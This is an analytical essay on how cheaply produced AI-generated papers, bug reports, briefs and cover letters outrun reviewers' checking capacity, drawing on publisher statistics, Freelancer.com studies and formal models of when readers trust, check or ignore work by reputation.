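# Institutional reputation as a substitute for checking AI-generated work

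## Why AI-generated work outruns the people who check it

Editors, software maintainers and judges often have to decide whether to rely on work they have no time to examine. They commonly go by who sent it, such as a known author, a respected university or a large law firm. This habit is much older than generative AI, but it matters more now because almost anyone can produce a plausible research paper, bug report or legal brief with very little effort, while an expert may still need hours to find out whether it is right.

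engrXiv, a server where engineers post papers before any journal has reviewed them, ran into this in 2025. Its moderators are volunteers. According to engrXiv's *Wrap of 2025* (2025), they suddenly faced a mass of papers that were "coherent enough to pass a casual glance" but had the technical equivalent of the six-fingered hands in AI-generated pictures. The moderators became stricter and declined roughly half of what arrived, and engrXiv now wants more volunteers and better tools. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data-transfer program, have had the same trouble with bug reports, and so have judges with briefs that cite cases nobody ever decided.

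A *submission* is a piece of work sent to a *recipient*, the person or body that must decide whether to rely on it. *Checking* means testing the content itself, by following the proof, reproducing the bug or reading the cited case. Looking over the formatting and letterhead does not count. *Checking capacity* is the expert time a recipient has for checking in a given period. *Reputation* is what a recipient infers about a submission's reliability from the submitter's past record, and *institutional reputation* is the part that comes from belonging to a university, firm, company or agency. A first-year lawyer has almost no record, but a judge may still give that lawyer's brief some of the trust the firm has earned.

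### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, traces the problem to how much work it takes to produce a plausible paper relative to checking one. Before language models, producing one took expertise, data, analysis and many rounds of revision. That work did not prove the paper right, but it acted as a rough filter, since people who could not or would not do it mostly never produced a convincing manuscript. Peer review, citation and journal prestige then filtered the papers that remained. AI has removed much of the work of producing a plausible paper but has not reduced the work of checking one nearly as much. On this account, the filters can fail even if authors are as honest and reviewers as careful as before.

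An author produces a paper once, but every reviewer or reader who wants to know whether it holds up has to check it separately. If 25 people want to build on a paper that takes four hours to check, and each of them checks it, that takes 100 hours of expert time. One person could check it and share the result, which is roughly what a journal is for, but then the other 24 have to trust the checker.

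Ma argues that the effort needed to check one submission, multiplied by the number of submissions, has to stay within the community's total capacity. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, apply the same limit to a single reader. A reader who has *B* hours and needs *c* hours to inspect each paper can cover a share *B*/(*cN*) of *N* papers. By their figures, the computer science section of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 13,732 new papers in October 2025 and 20,240 in October 2026. Someone who spends 20 hours a month on new papers, at six minutes each, gets through 200, which was about 1.5% of the section in October 2025 and 1.0% in October 2026. Six minutes is enough for an abstract and a figure or two. At four hours a paper, the same reader can properly check five a month, or about one in four thousand of the October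 2026 papers.

Most of the four hours goes to checking *validity*, meaning whether the evidence, methods and reasoning support the claims. Ma separates this from novelty (does the field already know it?) and significance (does it matter?). A specialist can often form a first opinion on novelty and significance from the abstract and knowledge of the field, although a final judgement may take longer. Validity can't be judged this way, because the reviewer has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, identify unstated assumptions, and confirm that the evidence supports the claims. The same division exists outside science. A maintainer may see at once that a reported flaw would be serious if it were real, but need an afternoon to establish that it isn't real.

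Ma attributes part of the work of checking a paper to its being written in prose. An author who has thought a problem through holds something like a network of claims, evidence and assumptions. Writing the paper turns that network into a sequence of sentences, from which each reviewer must reconstruct it. If an AI system wrote the paper and the author skipped the thinking, the network may never have existed, and the reviewer can spend a long time looking for it. To make checking easier, Ma proposes attaching a structured "blueprint" to the paper.

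### How large the load is

Science has the best figures because publishers count the manuscripts they receive. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects figures reported by Elsevier, Springer Nature and arXiv. *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026) gives those of the open-access publisher MDPI. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) covers early 2026 and is written by the manager of ScholarOne, a system many journals use to receive manuscripts.

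| Where the work arrives | Latest count | Growth on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals, 2025 | more than 4.2 million (3.5 million in 2024) | about 20% | Achim |
| Springer Nature journals, 2025 | 3.1 million | more than 30% | Achim |
| MDPI journals, 2025 | more than 669,000 | 12% | *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* |
| arXiv, all fields, 2025 | 284,486 (248,823 in 2024) | 14.3% | Achim |
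| arXiv, computer science, January–October 2026 | 156,364 | 36.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Journals on ScholarOne, first quarter of 2026 | not given | 33% | Dahl |

Achim cites an estimate that the number of scientific publications grew by about 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Growth in computer science has recently accelerated sharply. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 new papers in the field for the whole year, and arXiv had already passed that total in the first ten months of 2026.

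The publishers' totals overlap because a paper that one journal rejects usually goes to another, and each counts it as new. The totals therefore overstate how much research the world produces, but they are about right as a measure of the work facing recipients, because the second journal has to look at the paper afresh. Elsevier's press office says its journals received 3.5 million papers in a year and published 720,000 of them, about one in five. The gap between submissions and publications has since widened. RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), the results call of Elsevier's parent company, reports that submissions rose by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, while published articles rose by 7%.

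The growth is also uneven. Dahl found that journals that received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 got 81% more in early 2026, while those that received more than 1,500 got 20% more. The small journals have part-time editors and volunteer boards. Across the platform, desk rejections (refusals by an editor without peer review) rose from 1.69 per acceptance in 2022 to 2.49 in 2025. This rise is at best a loose proxy for falling quality, although Dahl treats it as a reasonable one. Editors who cannot find reviewers may also start refusing papers they would once have sent out for review.

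It is harder to say how much of this growth is due to AI. According to Dahl, the surge at small journals could come from low-effort AI-assisted papers or from growing fields looking for new outlets. RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, attributed the growth to more researchers, more research money and tools that make researchers more productive, and expected it to slow to low double digits. He added that worries about research integrity might be sending more authors to publishers with a longer history and a bigger brand, so some of Elsevier's growth may be due to its reputation. The most direct evidence for AI's part is a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, cited by Achim, which estimated that researchers produced 24–89% more manuscripts after they started using language models, depending on the field and the researcher. That increase is large enough to make AI a major cause, though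 it doesn't establish how much of the growth is due to AI.

Checking capacity is harder to count than submissions. Springer Nature, in its *Annual Report 2025*, reports more than a million reviewers and around 180,000 editors. With 3.1 million submissions, that is about three papers a year for each reviewer and 17 for each editor, not counting the additional reviews needed because journals generally want at least two for any paper they take seriously. Editors have difficulty getting particular people to agree to review, even though the average load seems bearable.

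Silverchair examined eight years of records from its ScholarOne system for its 2026 report on peer review. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), the number of invitations to review more than doubled after 2018, while the share accepted fell from 43% that year to 22% in 2024. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review. Silverchair also reports that for every 100 invitations, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer.

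Reviewers probably accept about as many reviews in total as they did in 2018, or slightly more, while submissions have climbed. This is a rough estimate, based on invitations having doubled and the acceptance rate having halved. The pool of reviewers grew by 54% over roughly the same period, so the average member accepts about a third fewer. Silverchair blames part of the shortage on poor searching, since the methods editors use most to find reviewers work worst and inviting someone they already know works best. Its report describes peer review as "still working: unevenly, inefficiently, under accumulating strain, but working". The decline did not start with AI. Achim cites a study of six journals in ecology and evolution in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

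### Why better models do not settle it

AI-generated work can be good. Ma recounts that an autonomous research system, AI Scientist-v2, wrote a manuscript that scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. People also write plenty of worthless papers without AI. Good and bad work look much the same when they arrive, and even a recipient who could identify all AI-generated work would lose real results by refusing it.

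In Achim's formal model, the harm comes from the editor's inability to observe quality directly, not from a growing number of researchers, which the model holds fixed. Each researcher knows how promising their own project is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it is. Ambitious work is hard to produce, so strong researchers can set themselves apart by doing it. As production gets easier, weaker researchers can imitate them, so the editor has to demand ever more ambitious projects, which take longer to review. Past a certain point, no finite amount of reviewer time is enough, and the editor must start treating stronger and weaker researchers alike. The average paper under review gets worse, and reviewers give less time because they expect it to contribute less to science. Beyond a threshold, verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even under the editor's best available policy.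 If the editor can observe quality directly, however, easier production never reduces verified knowledge or reviewer time, and may increase both. This is a theorem about an idealised journal, not a measurement of a real one, but it correctly identifies the difficulty of judging quality as the source of the problem.

Ma doubts that better models will be enough to solve the problem, even if they make fewer mistakes and catch more of them. Even when the best systems are highly reliable, paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) and hurried authors can keep using worse ones, and institutions that reward publication counts will keep giving them an incentive to do so. This argument seems hard to rebut. Ma also argues that better generation lets one person produce many more papers, while better checking has to be applied to each paper separately. This is less convincing, because a good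 automated checker could also run on thousands of papers at once. Ma supports it with benchmarks on which AI systems missed most of the significant errors in manuscripts, but such evidence dates quickly. Software such as Lean can already check a fully formalised mathematical proof mechanically, but most of science and most of law have no equivalent.

Better models could reduce the share of unsound papers and still increase the number that go unchecked, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 submissions, half of them unsound, and can check only 100. Checking at random exposes about 50 unsound papers and misses 450. If better models cut the unsound share to a tenth, the editor misses only about 90. That is a great improvement, and for low-stakes uses the editor might reasonably stop worrying, although the remaining faults are harder to find because only one check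 in ten now exposes an unsound paper. But if the same models also raise the number of submissions to 10,000 and the editor can still check only 100, about 990 unsound papers go unchecked, more than twice as many as at the start. The editor can judge the 9,900 unchecked submissions only by their titles, the quality of their prose and the names on the first page.

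## How good writing stopped being evidence of good work

When a convincing text took real work to write, many people with poor results never produced one, so a hurried editor could reasonably treat good writing as some evidence of good work.

### Costly signals

Economists call this a *costly signal*, a visible feature that helps distinguish good work from bad because weak submitters find it harder to produce. Michael Spence explained the logic in 1973, using education as the example. A degree can help an employer identify able workers even if it taught them nothing, provided less able people find it harder to get one.

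Suppose a job attracts strong and weak applicants, and each gains $60 if the employer takes them for strong. A cover letter can address particular points in the job post. Each point takes a strong applicant $5 worth of time, because they already understand the job, and a weak applicant $15 worth. If the employer treats anyone who addresses five points as strong, a strong applicant spends $25 to gain $60. A weak one would have to spend $75, so they send a generic letter. The employer can then tell the two apart by counting points, without testing anybody.

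Then AI cuts the cost of a point to $1 for the strong applicant and $1.50 for the weak one, who still needs a little longer to fix the draft. Five points now cost $5 and $7.50, so everyone sends a tailored letter. If one applicant in four is strong, the chance that a tailored letter comes from a strong applicant is now also one in four, the same as the employer would have guessed before opening it.

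The employer could ask for more points. At 41 points the weak applicant would have to spend $61.50 and would again give up, while the strong one would spend $41. Few job posts, however, contain 41 points to address. In general, if being taken for strong is worth *G*, and a point costs *s* to the strong and *w* to the weak, the employer has to ask for slightly more than *G*/*w* points. That costs the strong applicant about *G* × *s*/*w*, so only the ratio of the two costs matters. Here the ratio rose from one third to two thirds, and the cheapest letter that still separates the two applicants went from about $20 to about $40. If AI made a point cost the same for both, no number of points would separate them.

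### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where employers post small remote jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short letter. On 19 April 2023, the site gave subscribers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job post. Employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5,800,993 bids on 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlapped with those in its job post.

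Before the AI tool launched, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored had a 17% better chance of winning the job. A one-standard-deviation improvement in reputation ranking was associated with a gain more than three times as large, so employers were already relying on reputation.

Cui and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to isolate the tool's effect. They subtracted the change in letters among freelancers without access from the change among those with access, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, so they had to assume that its effect had settled within a month. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Freelancers who had written the most generic letters improved most, which narrowed the gap, as the example assumes. More than three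 quarters of the AI-written letters were sent within a minute of the click. Access may also have raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer before hiring) by about 5%, but this estimate did not hold up in their robustness checks.

The evidence on reputation comes from a simpler comparison of the whole market before and after the launch. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, while the link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which the site calculates from past reviews, strengthened by 22%. This is the most direct measurement available of recipients relying less on the text and more on the sender's record. However, it concerns hiring in 2023, and the comparison of correlations had no control group, so other events that spring may have contributed. The shift also appeared only in callbacks, and reputation did not become a better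 predictor of who got an offer.

The 22% may also reflect the order in which Freelancer.com lists bids, which depends mainly on reputation. This makes the list a mild *reputation gate*, meaning a rule that admits or ranks submissions by the submitter's standing before anyone looks at the content. If employers got bored with polished letters and stopped reading nearer the top of the list, they would produce the same statistic without having decided to trust reputation more. Newcomers at the bottom of the list would fare much the same under either explanation.

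Freelancers who did not use the tool also lost out. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some of them may have used ChatGPT elsewhere, which the site could not record, but many presumably wrote their own letters and got less credit from employers for tailoring them than before. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch discounted tailoring by about 51%, compared with 28.5% for those who had not, perhaps because the first group remembered what letters used to look like.

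### Who loses when the signal goes

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages. They suggest that employers replaced the letter with work histories. That may be right, but these overall figures can't show whether the better freelancers still got the work.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) tried to find out in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on the same site from 2021 to mid-2024. They had a language model grade each letter on nine questions, such as whether the writer had evidently read the job post, and used click data to measure how long each freelancer took between opening the post and applying. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who took longer wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average time was only about a minute and a half, so the letters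 can't have contained much technical insight, but they were useful because they showed that the freelancer had made an effort.

Among letters written with the site's AI tool, this relationship reversed, and letters that took more time tended to be less tailored. Tailoring also stopped predicting five-star results. Time spent still predicted them almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent on a letter.

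Employers responded much as the 2023 data suggest. Before ChatGPT, they valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a bid about $26 lower. By the spring of 2024 that had fallen to $15, while the equivalent figure for reputation had risen from $28 to $46. The two studies cover the same platform, so they aren't fully independent, but the second uses a different measure and runs a year longer. In the second study, the average job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29, and employers seem to have considered about 17 of them, up from 12.

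To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. This is partly because able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they do badly when price is the main difference between bids. Employers ended up about as well off as before, since they got weaker workers at lower prices.

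Employers in this simulation were free to use reputation, but it could not make up for the lost signal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible about a freelancer, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. However, their model lets a freelancer's ability differ from one job to the next, and a general score could hardly predict that well. The 19% and 14% are also simulated effects of losing the signal completely, while on the real site it lost only part of its value. Still, they give reason to doubt that work histories replaced the letters as smoothly as the stable totals suggest.

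Experiments support this, with an important exception. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, gave job applicants and start-up founders access to ChatGPT and found that employers and investors became 4–9% less accurate at picking the good ones. Accuracy improved when the applicants or founders came from non-English-speaking countries. Their model allows for both results because accuracy depends on how AI changes experts' writing relative to non-experts'. If poor English was hiding an expert's good work, AI can make the expert easier to tell apart from a non-expert.

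### Complex prose in research papers

The best evidence from science is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, in which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before ChatGPT with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, and dated each author's adoption of AI from the first paper it flagged. After adoption, authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who had not adopted AI. The largest increase, 89%, was among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, for whom writing in English had presumably been hardest.

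They then asked whether the writing still indicated anything about the quality of the research. Their measure of writing complexity rises with the length of sentences and words. Most people mean something else by good writing, but readers tend to take complexity as a sign of substance. As a proxy for research quality, they used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared when they used reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, so the finding does not depend on publication being a good proxy.

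Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. Authors chose whether to use AI, and those with weaker papers may have used it more. The detector also misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily, so the AI-assisted group probably contains too many people who barely edited it. The reversal may therefore describe careless use of AI better than use in general. The models of 2023 and early 2024 also had a recognisable style that newer ones may not share.

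Editors can make little practical use of the reversal anyway. They would need to know which papers involved AI, so that they could count complex prose against those papers and in favor of the rest. Without that knowledge, the two groups are mixed together and the opposite tendencies partly cancel. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that editors and reviewers may instead rely more on who the authors are and where they work, which would undo some of the benefit that AI brought to researchers outside the English-speaking world. They did not test this prediction.

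### Why a careful editor cannot simply adapt

An editor might sensibly judge a paper by something harder to fake than its prose, such as the ambition of the project, but this has limits. In Achim's model of a journal, where ambition is the signal that is hard to fake, those limits remain even when the editor uses the best possible rule for assigning reviewers' time.

Researchers in the model want others to verify their work, so a thorough review is a kind of reward, which the editor attaches to ambitious projects so that it goes to the stronger researchers. That works only as long as weaker researchers don't take on ambitious projects just to get the better review, which requires that

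*what a weaker researcher gains from the better treatment* ≤ *what the more ambitious project costs them in extra work*.

When papers take less work to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones with less extra effort. Suppose a more ambitious project used to take a weaker researcher 30 extra days and now takes three. To deter imitation, the editor can demand far more ambitious projects, but reviewers then have to check all the additional material. Or the editor can reduce the reward until it is not worth three days' work.

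To make imitation less tempting, the editor shrinks the reward for strong work by reviewing the strongest papers less thoroughly than they deserve. The weakest papers get more review than they deserve, so that their authors have less reason to imitate strong work. The editor knows that moving an hour of review from the weak papers to the strong ones would establish more knowledge, but the move would set off the imitation that the rule exists to prevent. As production costs approach zero, the extra verification the editor can offer strong work shrinks to nothing, at least in the version of the model where a researcher's quality only scales the value of a successful check. Whether verified knowledge then levels off or keeps falling depends on assumptions about how efficiently reviewers can check different kinds of project.

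The result depends on the assumption that AI makes papers easier to write without making reviewers' time less scarce. Achim shows that better checking tools would help, and that a submission fee that rises with the ambition of the paper could too. Information about researchers from outside the submission would also help, and beyond a certain point it becomes more valuable to the editor as papers get easier to produce.

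That last result is probably the best theoretical case for considering who wrote a paper and where they work. But Achim's proof requires information that sorts researchers by quality and that they cannot manipulate. The examples given include informative desk screening and evidence about research methods. An author's past record might qualify, but a university's name is more doubtful because everyone who works there can use it, whatever the quality of their paper.

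### Readers who do not discount

Many recipients don't notice when good writing stops being evidence of good work, at least in everyday messages, contrary to the assumption so far. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to give their impression of the sender. They told some participants that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI.

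Participants who knew that AI had written the email judged the sender harshly. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) similarly reports that readers treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. But Zhu and Molnar's participants who were told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if a human had written the email. This is hard to justify, because a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI wrote a message should end up about 30% of the way from the favourable impression to the unfavourable one. Even participants who had just read that AI might have written the email were still too generous. The practice was familiar to them, since 46% of the sample admitted using AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

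These were hypothetical emails with nothing at stake, and people may have grown more suspicious since. The employers on Freelancer.com were spending their own money and could compare about 50 letters for each job, so they could see that all the letters had improved at once, which someone who receives a single email can't. A journal editor or a judge is probably between the two. If so, some recipients will turn to reputation because they no longer trust the prose, while others will keep trusting the prose and see no need for anything else.

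### What can still work as a signal

Some theorists expect signalling to survive. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models a market in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers can't tell the difference. Weaker workers buy it, which raises the standard that stronger workers must meet to stand out. Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest workers end up working harder than they did before it existed. Employers can still tell stronger workers from weaker ones. Where the work has no value except as a signal, as with a student's essay, no student is better off in this outcome. If workers can also sell AI output directly and AI is abundant, the signal no longer depends on effort at all.

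Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches a similar result, but also finds cases in which the new standard is so high that strong applicants don't try to meet it and everyone sends the same thing. Adding a second kind of evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, helps. Strong applicants have their greatest advantage in the trial, so they rely on it first and polish the application only if the trial is too short to distinguish them from weaker applicants. But supervising the trial again takes expert time.

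There is some evidence that supervised tests still work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some also competed in elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants. Yao could not observe AI use, and inferred it from habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users outside the elite contests who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, but there was no clear relation among those who had got into the contests. The same practice record could belong to someone who was learning with AI or someone who was having it solve the problems, and the supervised qualifying rounds appear to have distinguished between them. This evidence is suggestive at most, because AI use was inferred and the study was not an experiment.

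A recipient who relies on the sender's record instead of the text needs that record to still predict the quality of the sender's work. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, tested this using 444,698 participations from 2010 to 2026 on Kaggle, a site that runs data-analysis competitions. Recent medals kept most of their power to predict performance after AI arrived. Old medals predicted very little, even before AI. Using data from before AI, Yao fitted an index that gave recent medals more weight. It explained later performance about 13% better than the lifetime ranks that Kaggle displays, although the ranks were still better at identifying the very best competitors.

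That is encouraging for reputation, but Kaggle awards its medals by scoring predictions against hidden answers, so a medal records the result of a check. By contrast, AI can lengthen a list of preprints or a portfolio of polished reports without anybody having checked the work.

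## How readers choose whom to trust, check or ignore

An editor who no longer learns much from a paper's prose, but knows something about its author, can ignore the paper, check it, or use it without checking. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) works out when each option is best and how that changes when AI makes papers easy to write.

### The reading rule

Kuhle describes each author by a single number, the reputation *ρ*, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader gains *V* from using a correct paper and suffers damage *D* from using a wrong one. A check costs *c* and always reveals whether the paper is correct, so a reader who checks uses only correct papers. On average, the reader gets:

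- 0 from ignoring the paper
- *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D* from trusting it
- *ρV* − *c* from checking it

Checking a paper is better than ignoring it if *ρV* is at least *c*, which means that *ρ* is at least *c*/*V*. Checking brings the same gain from correct papers as trusting does and avoids the damage from wrong ones, so it is better than trusting if (1 − *ρ*)*D* is at least *c*, which means that *ρ* is at most 1 − *c*/*D*. The reader should therefore ignore authors whose *ρ* is below *c*/*V*, check those from *c*/*V* up to 1 − *c*/*D*, and trust the rest.

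Suppose *V* is 1 and *D* is 2. If a check costs 0.2, readers check authors with reputations between 0.20 and 0.90. If it costs 0.5, they check only those between 0.50 and 0.75. At a cost of 2/3, both cutoffs equal 2/3 and readers check nobody. When the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.5, readers stop checking an author with a reputation of 0.8 and simply trust them, and they start ignoring an author with a reputation of 0.4, whom they would previously have checked.

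Kuhle also reads the rule as a description of how a journal handles papers. In this reading, a journal ignores a paper by desk-rejecting it, checks it by sending it to referees, and trusts it by accepting it on the author's name or after a lighter review.

### What cheap writing does to the rule

A reviewer who checks a paper gives up *c*, the value of what they could have done with the same hours on another paper. When reviewers have more papers to choose from, *c* rises, even if each check takes as long as before.

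The number of papers depends on what authors gain from them. In the model, an author gains *b*₀ from every paper, for example because hiring committees count publications, and a further *b* if readers use it. The effort of writing *n* papers subtracts *c*ᵥᵥ*n*²/2 from the author's total gain, where *c*ᵥᵥ is higher when papers take more effort to write. The author does best by writing (*b*₀ + *bu*)/*c*ᵥᵥ papers, where *u* is the chance that readers use each one. That chance is 0 for ignored authors, *ρ* for checked authors and 1 for trusted authors.

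Take the case where reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *b*₀ and *b* both equal 1. In units of 1/*c*ᵥᵥ, an ignored author writes 1, a checked author 1 + *ρ* and a trusted author 2. When a check costs 0.2, the totals are:

- ignored: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- checked: 0.7 × 1.55 = 1.085, because 1 + *ρ* averages 1.55 between 0.20 and 0.90
- trusted: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

Readers check 1.085 out of 1.485, or 73%. When a check costs 0.5, they check 0.406 out of 1.406, or 29%. The average reputation of trusted authors falls from 0.95 to 0.875, so the share of trusted papers that are wrong rises from 5% to 12.5%.

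These percentages understate the change, because readers check the same number of papers in both cases while the total grows about two and a half times. If there were 1,000 papers to begin with, the approximate numbers are:

| | Check costs 0.2 | Check costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 1,000 | 2,530 |
| Ignored | 135 | 900 |
| Checked | 730 | 730 |
| Trusted without a check | 135 | 900 |
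| Wrong papers that readers trust | 7 | 112 |
| Correct papers that readers ignore | 13 | 225 |

A fall of about 63% in the cost of writing is enough to get from the first column to the second.

Readers are still better off in this example. If each correct paper they use counts as 1 and each wrong one as −2, their total rises from about 536 to about 1,021, because most of the extra papers they trust are correct. This assumes that the nine-hundredth trusted paper is as valuable as the first, and Kuhle also assumes that using a paper takes no time. If many of the extra papers repeat each other or take a day to absorb, the gain could be much smaller or disappear.

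As the cost of writing approaches zero, the number of papers grows without limit while the number of checks stays the same, so the share that readers check approaches zero. The cost of a check rises to *VD*/(*V* + *D*), and both cutoffs meet at *D*/(*V* + *D*). Readers then use a paper if its author's reputation is above that cutoff and ignore it otherwise, whatever the paper contains. In the example, the cutoff is 2/3, one in six trusted papers is wrong, and one in three ignored papers is right. If a wrong paper did nine times as much damage as a correct one did good, the cutoff would be 0.9.

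The range of authors whom readers check can also widen. The cutoffs depend on the cost of writing only through the ratio *Ac*ᵥᵥ/*κ*, where *A* is the total time readers have for checking and *κ* is the time one check takes. With *A* fixed, the range widens only if checking time falls by a larger percentage than the cost of writing. If AI cuts the cost of writing by 90%, a tool that cuts checking time by 80% still leaves the range narrower than before, while one that cuts it by 95% widens it. Recruiting more reviewers can also widen the range, but offsetting the 90% cut alone would take ten times as much reviewer time. Kuhle also considers AI summaries and AI referees, which create other problems when the papers and the referees share the same AI's errors.

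### Where the assumptions fail

In Kuhle's model, all readers know every author's reputation exactly, while the editor in Achim's model has no record to consult. Most editors have a rough idea of some authors' reputations and no idea of the rest.

Misjudging an author's reputation can hurt readers. Suppose checking a paper takes effort worth 0.5, and readers rate an author at 0.8 when the true figure is 0.5. They trust the author and lose 0.5 per paper on average, when checking would have let them break even. They may not discover the mistake for a long time, because they don't check authors they trust. They also won't notice if an author they ignore has improved. Checks give readers fresh evidence only about authors in the middle range, and that range shrinks as writing takes less effort. Reputations could therefore become less accurate while readers depend on them more.

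The model also treats reputation as fixed, though Kuhle notes that it may come from work published before the flood of AI-generated papers. An author who earned a reputation of 0.95 by writing two careful papers a year may not deserve it for twenty papers written with AI. In the model, however, authors can write more without becoming less careful.

Old Kaggle medals, which predicted little in Yao's study, suggest how quickly a record can go stale. Before the AI era, a medal won within the past year predicted a finish about 10–12 percentile points higher. In the AI era, medals less than a year old accounted for 95% of what all medals could explain. Even Yao's best index of past medals explained only about 5% of the differences in performance within a contest. The record is still of some use, since 32% of the top tenth of entrants by lifetime rank finished in the top tenth of their contest,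 compared with 14% of entrants chosen at random. But it doesn't give readers the probability that a particular piece of work is right.

Authors in the model cannot buy or borrow a reputation, although they would have good reason to. An author's net benefit grows with the square of the benefit per paper, so in the example a trusted author gets four times as much as an ignored one. The absolute gap widens as writing gets easier.

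Checks are also imperfect. Kuhle shows in a footnote that if a check catches only a share *η* of errors, its payoff falls to *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *η*)*D* − *c*. Poor refereeing therefore narrows the range of authors worth checking, much as scarce refereeing does. If checks catch half of all errors at a cost of 0.2, the range shrinks from 0.20–0.90 to 0.60–0.80. Many lower-ranked authors drop out because a wrong paper would pass too often, and many higher-ranked ones because the check no longer removes enough risk. Checks of this quality stop being worthwhile at a cost of 1/3, half the limit for perfect checks.

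### When it is rational to take someone's word

Kuhle's rule covers how to use a reputation but not why a reader is entitled to rely on one. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can rationally believe something without seeing the evidence, or even being able to understand it, as long as they have good reason to think someone else has it.

Hardwig's main example is a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper had been calculated. According to Hardwig, scientists repeat each other's experiments only if the experiment is important and something about it looks wrong. If a belief were rational only for people who had checked the evidence themselves, most of what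 scientists believe would be irrational.

Hardwig argues that laypeople who insist on thinking for themselves about expert matters usually end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so they ought to defer to experts. He allows them to refuse if they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He grants that laypeople will sometimes believe impostors, and that they may have to suspend judgement when experts disagree.

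This stronger conclusion depends on the expert being more competent than the person deciding. It applies better to a judge hearing evidence about metallurgy than to a software maintainer who could understand a bug report but has forty others to read. The maintainer has no general duty to defer, and should do so only when checking would be a greater burden than the damage it is likely to prevent, as in Kuhle's rule.

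Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For a research paper, that has normally been one of the authors. If an author submits an AI-generated proof without following its steps, readers who trust the author are relying on someone who may have no more evidence than they do. The author might still have good reasons to trust the AI, such as its success with many similar proofs, but then the AI's record supports the proof and the author's own record adds little. Trusting the author makes sense if the author has checked the proof or has a sound reason to think it didn't need checking.

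Hardwig worries less about bias and bad faith among peers, because peers can test each other's arguments and will expose the culprits. This is less reassuring if the peers have also stopped checking.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought trust need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it seem. A novice who cannot judge an expert's reasons may still have evidence about the expert. Goldman considers experts' performance in argument, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

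Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because anybody can later check some answers that only an expert could give at the time. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't follow a software patch can see whether the program stops crashing. Goldman admits that novices can get hold of such records only occasionally, and that a juror, for example, can't go out and look for them.

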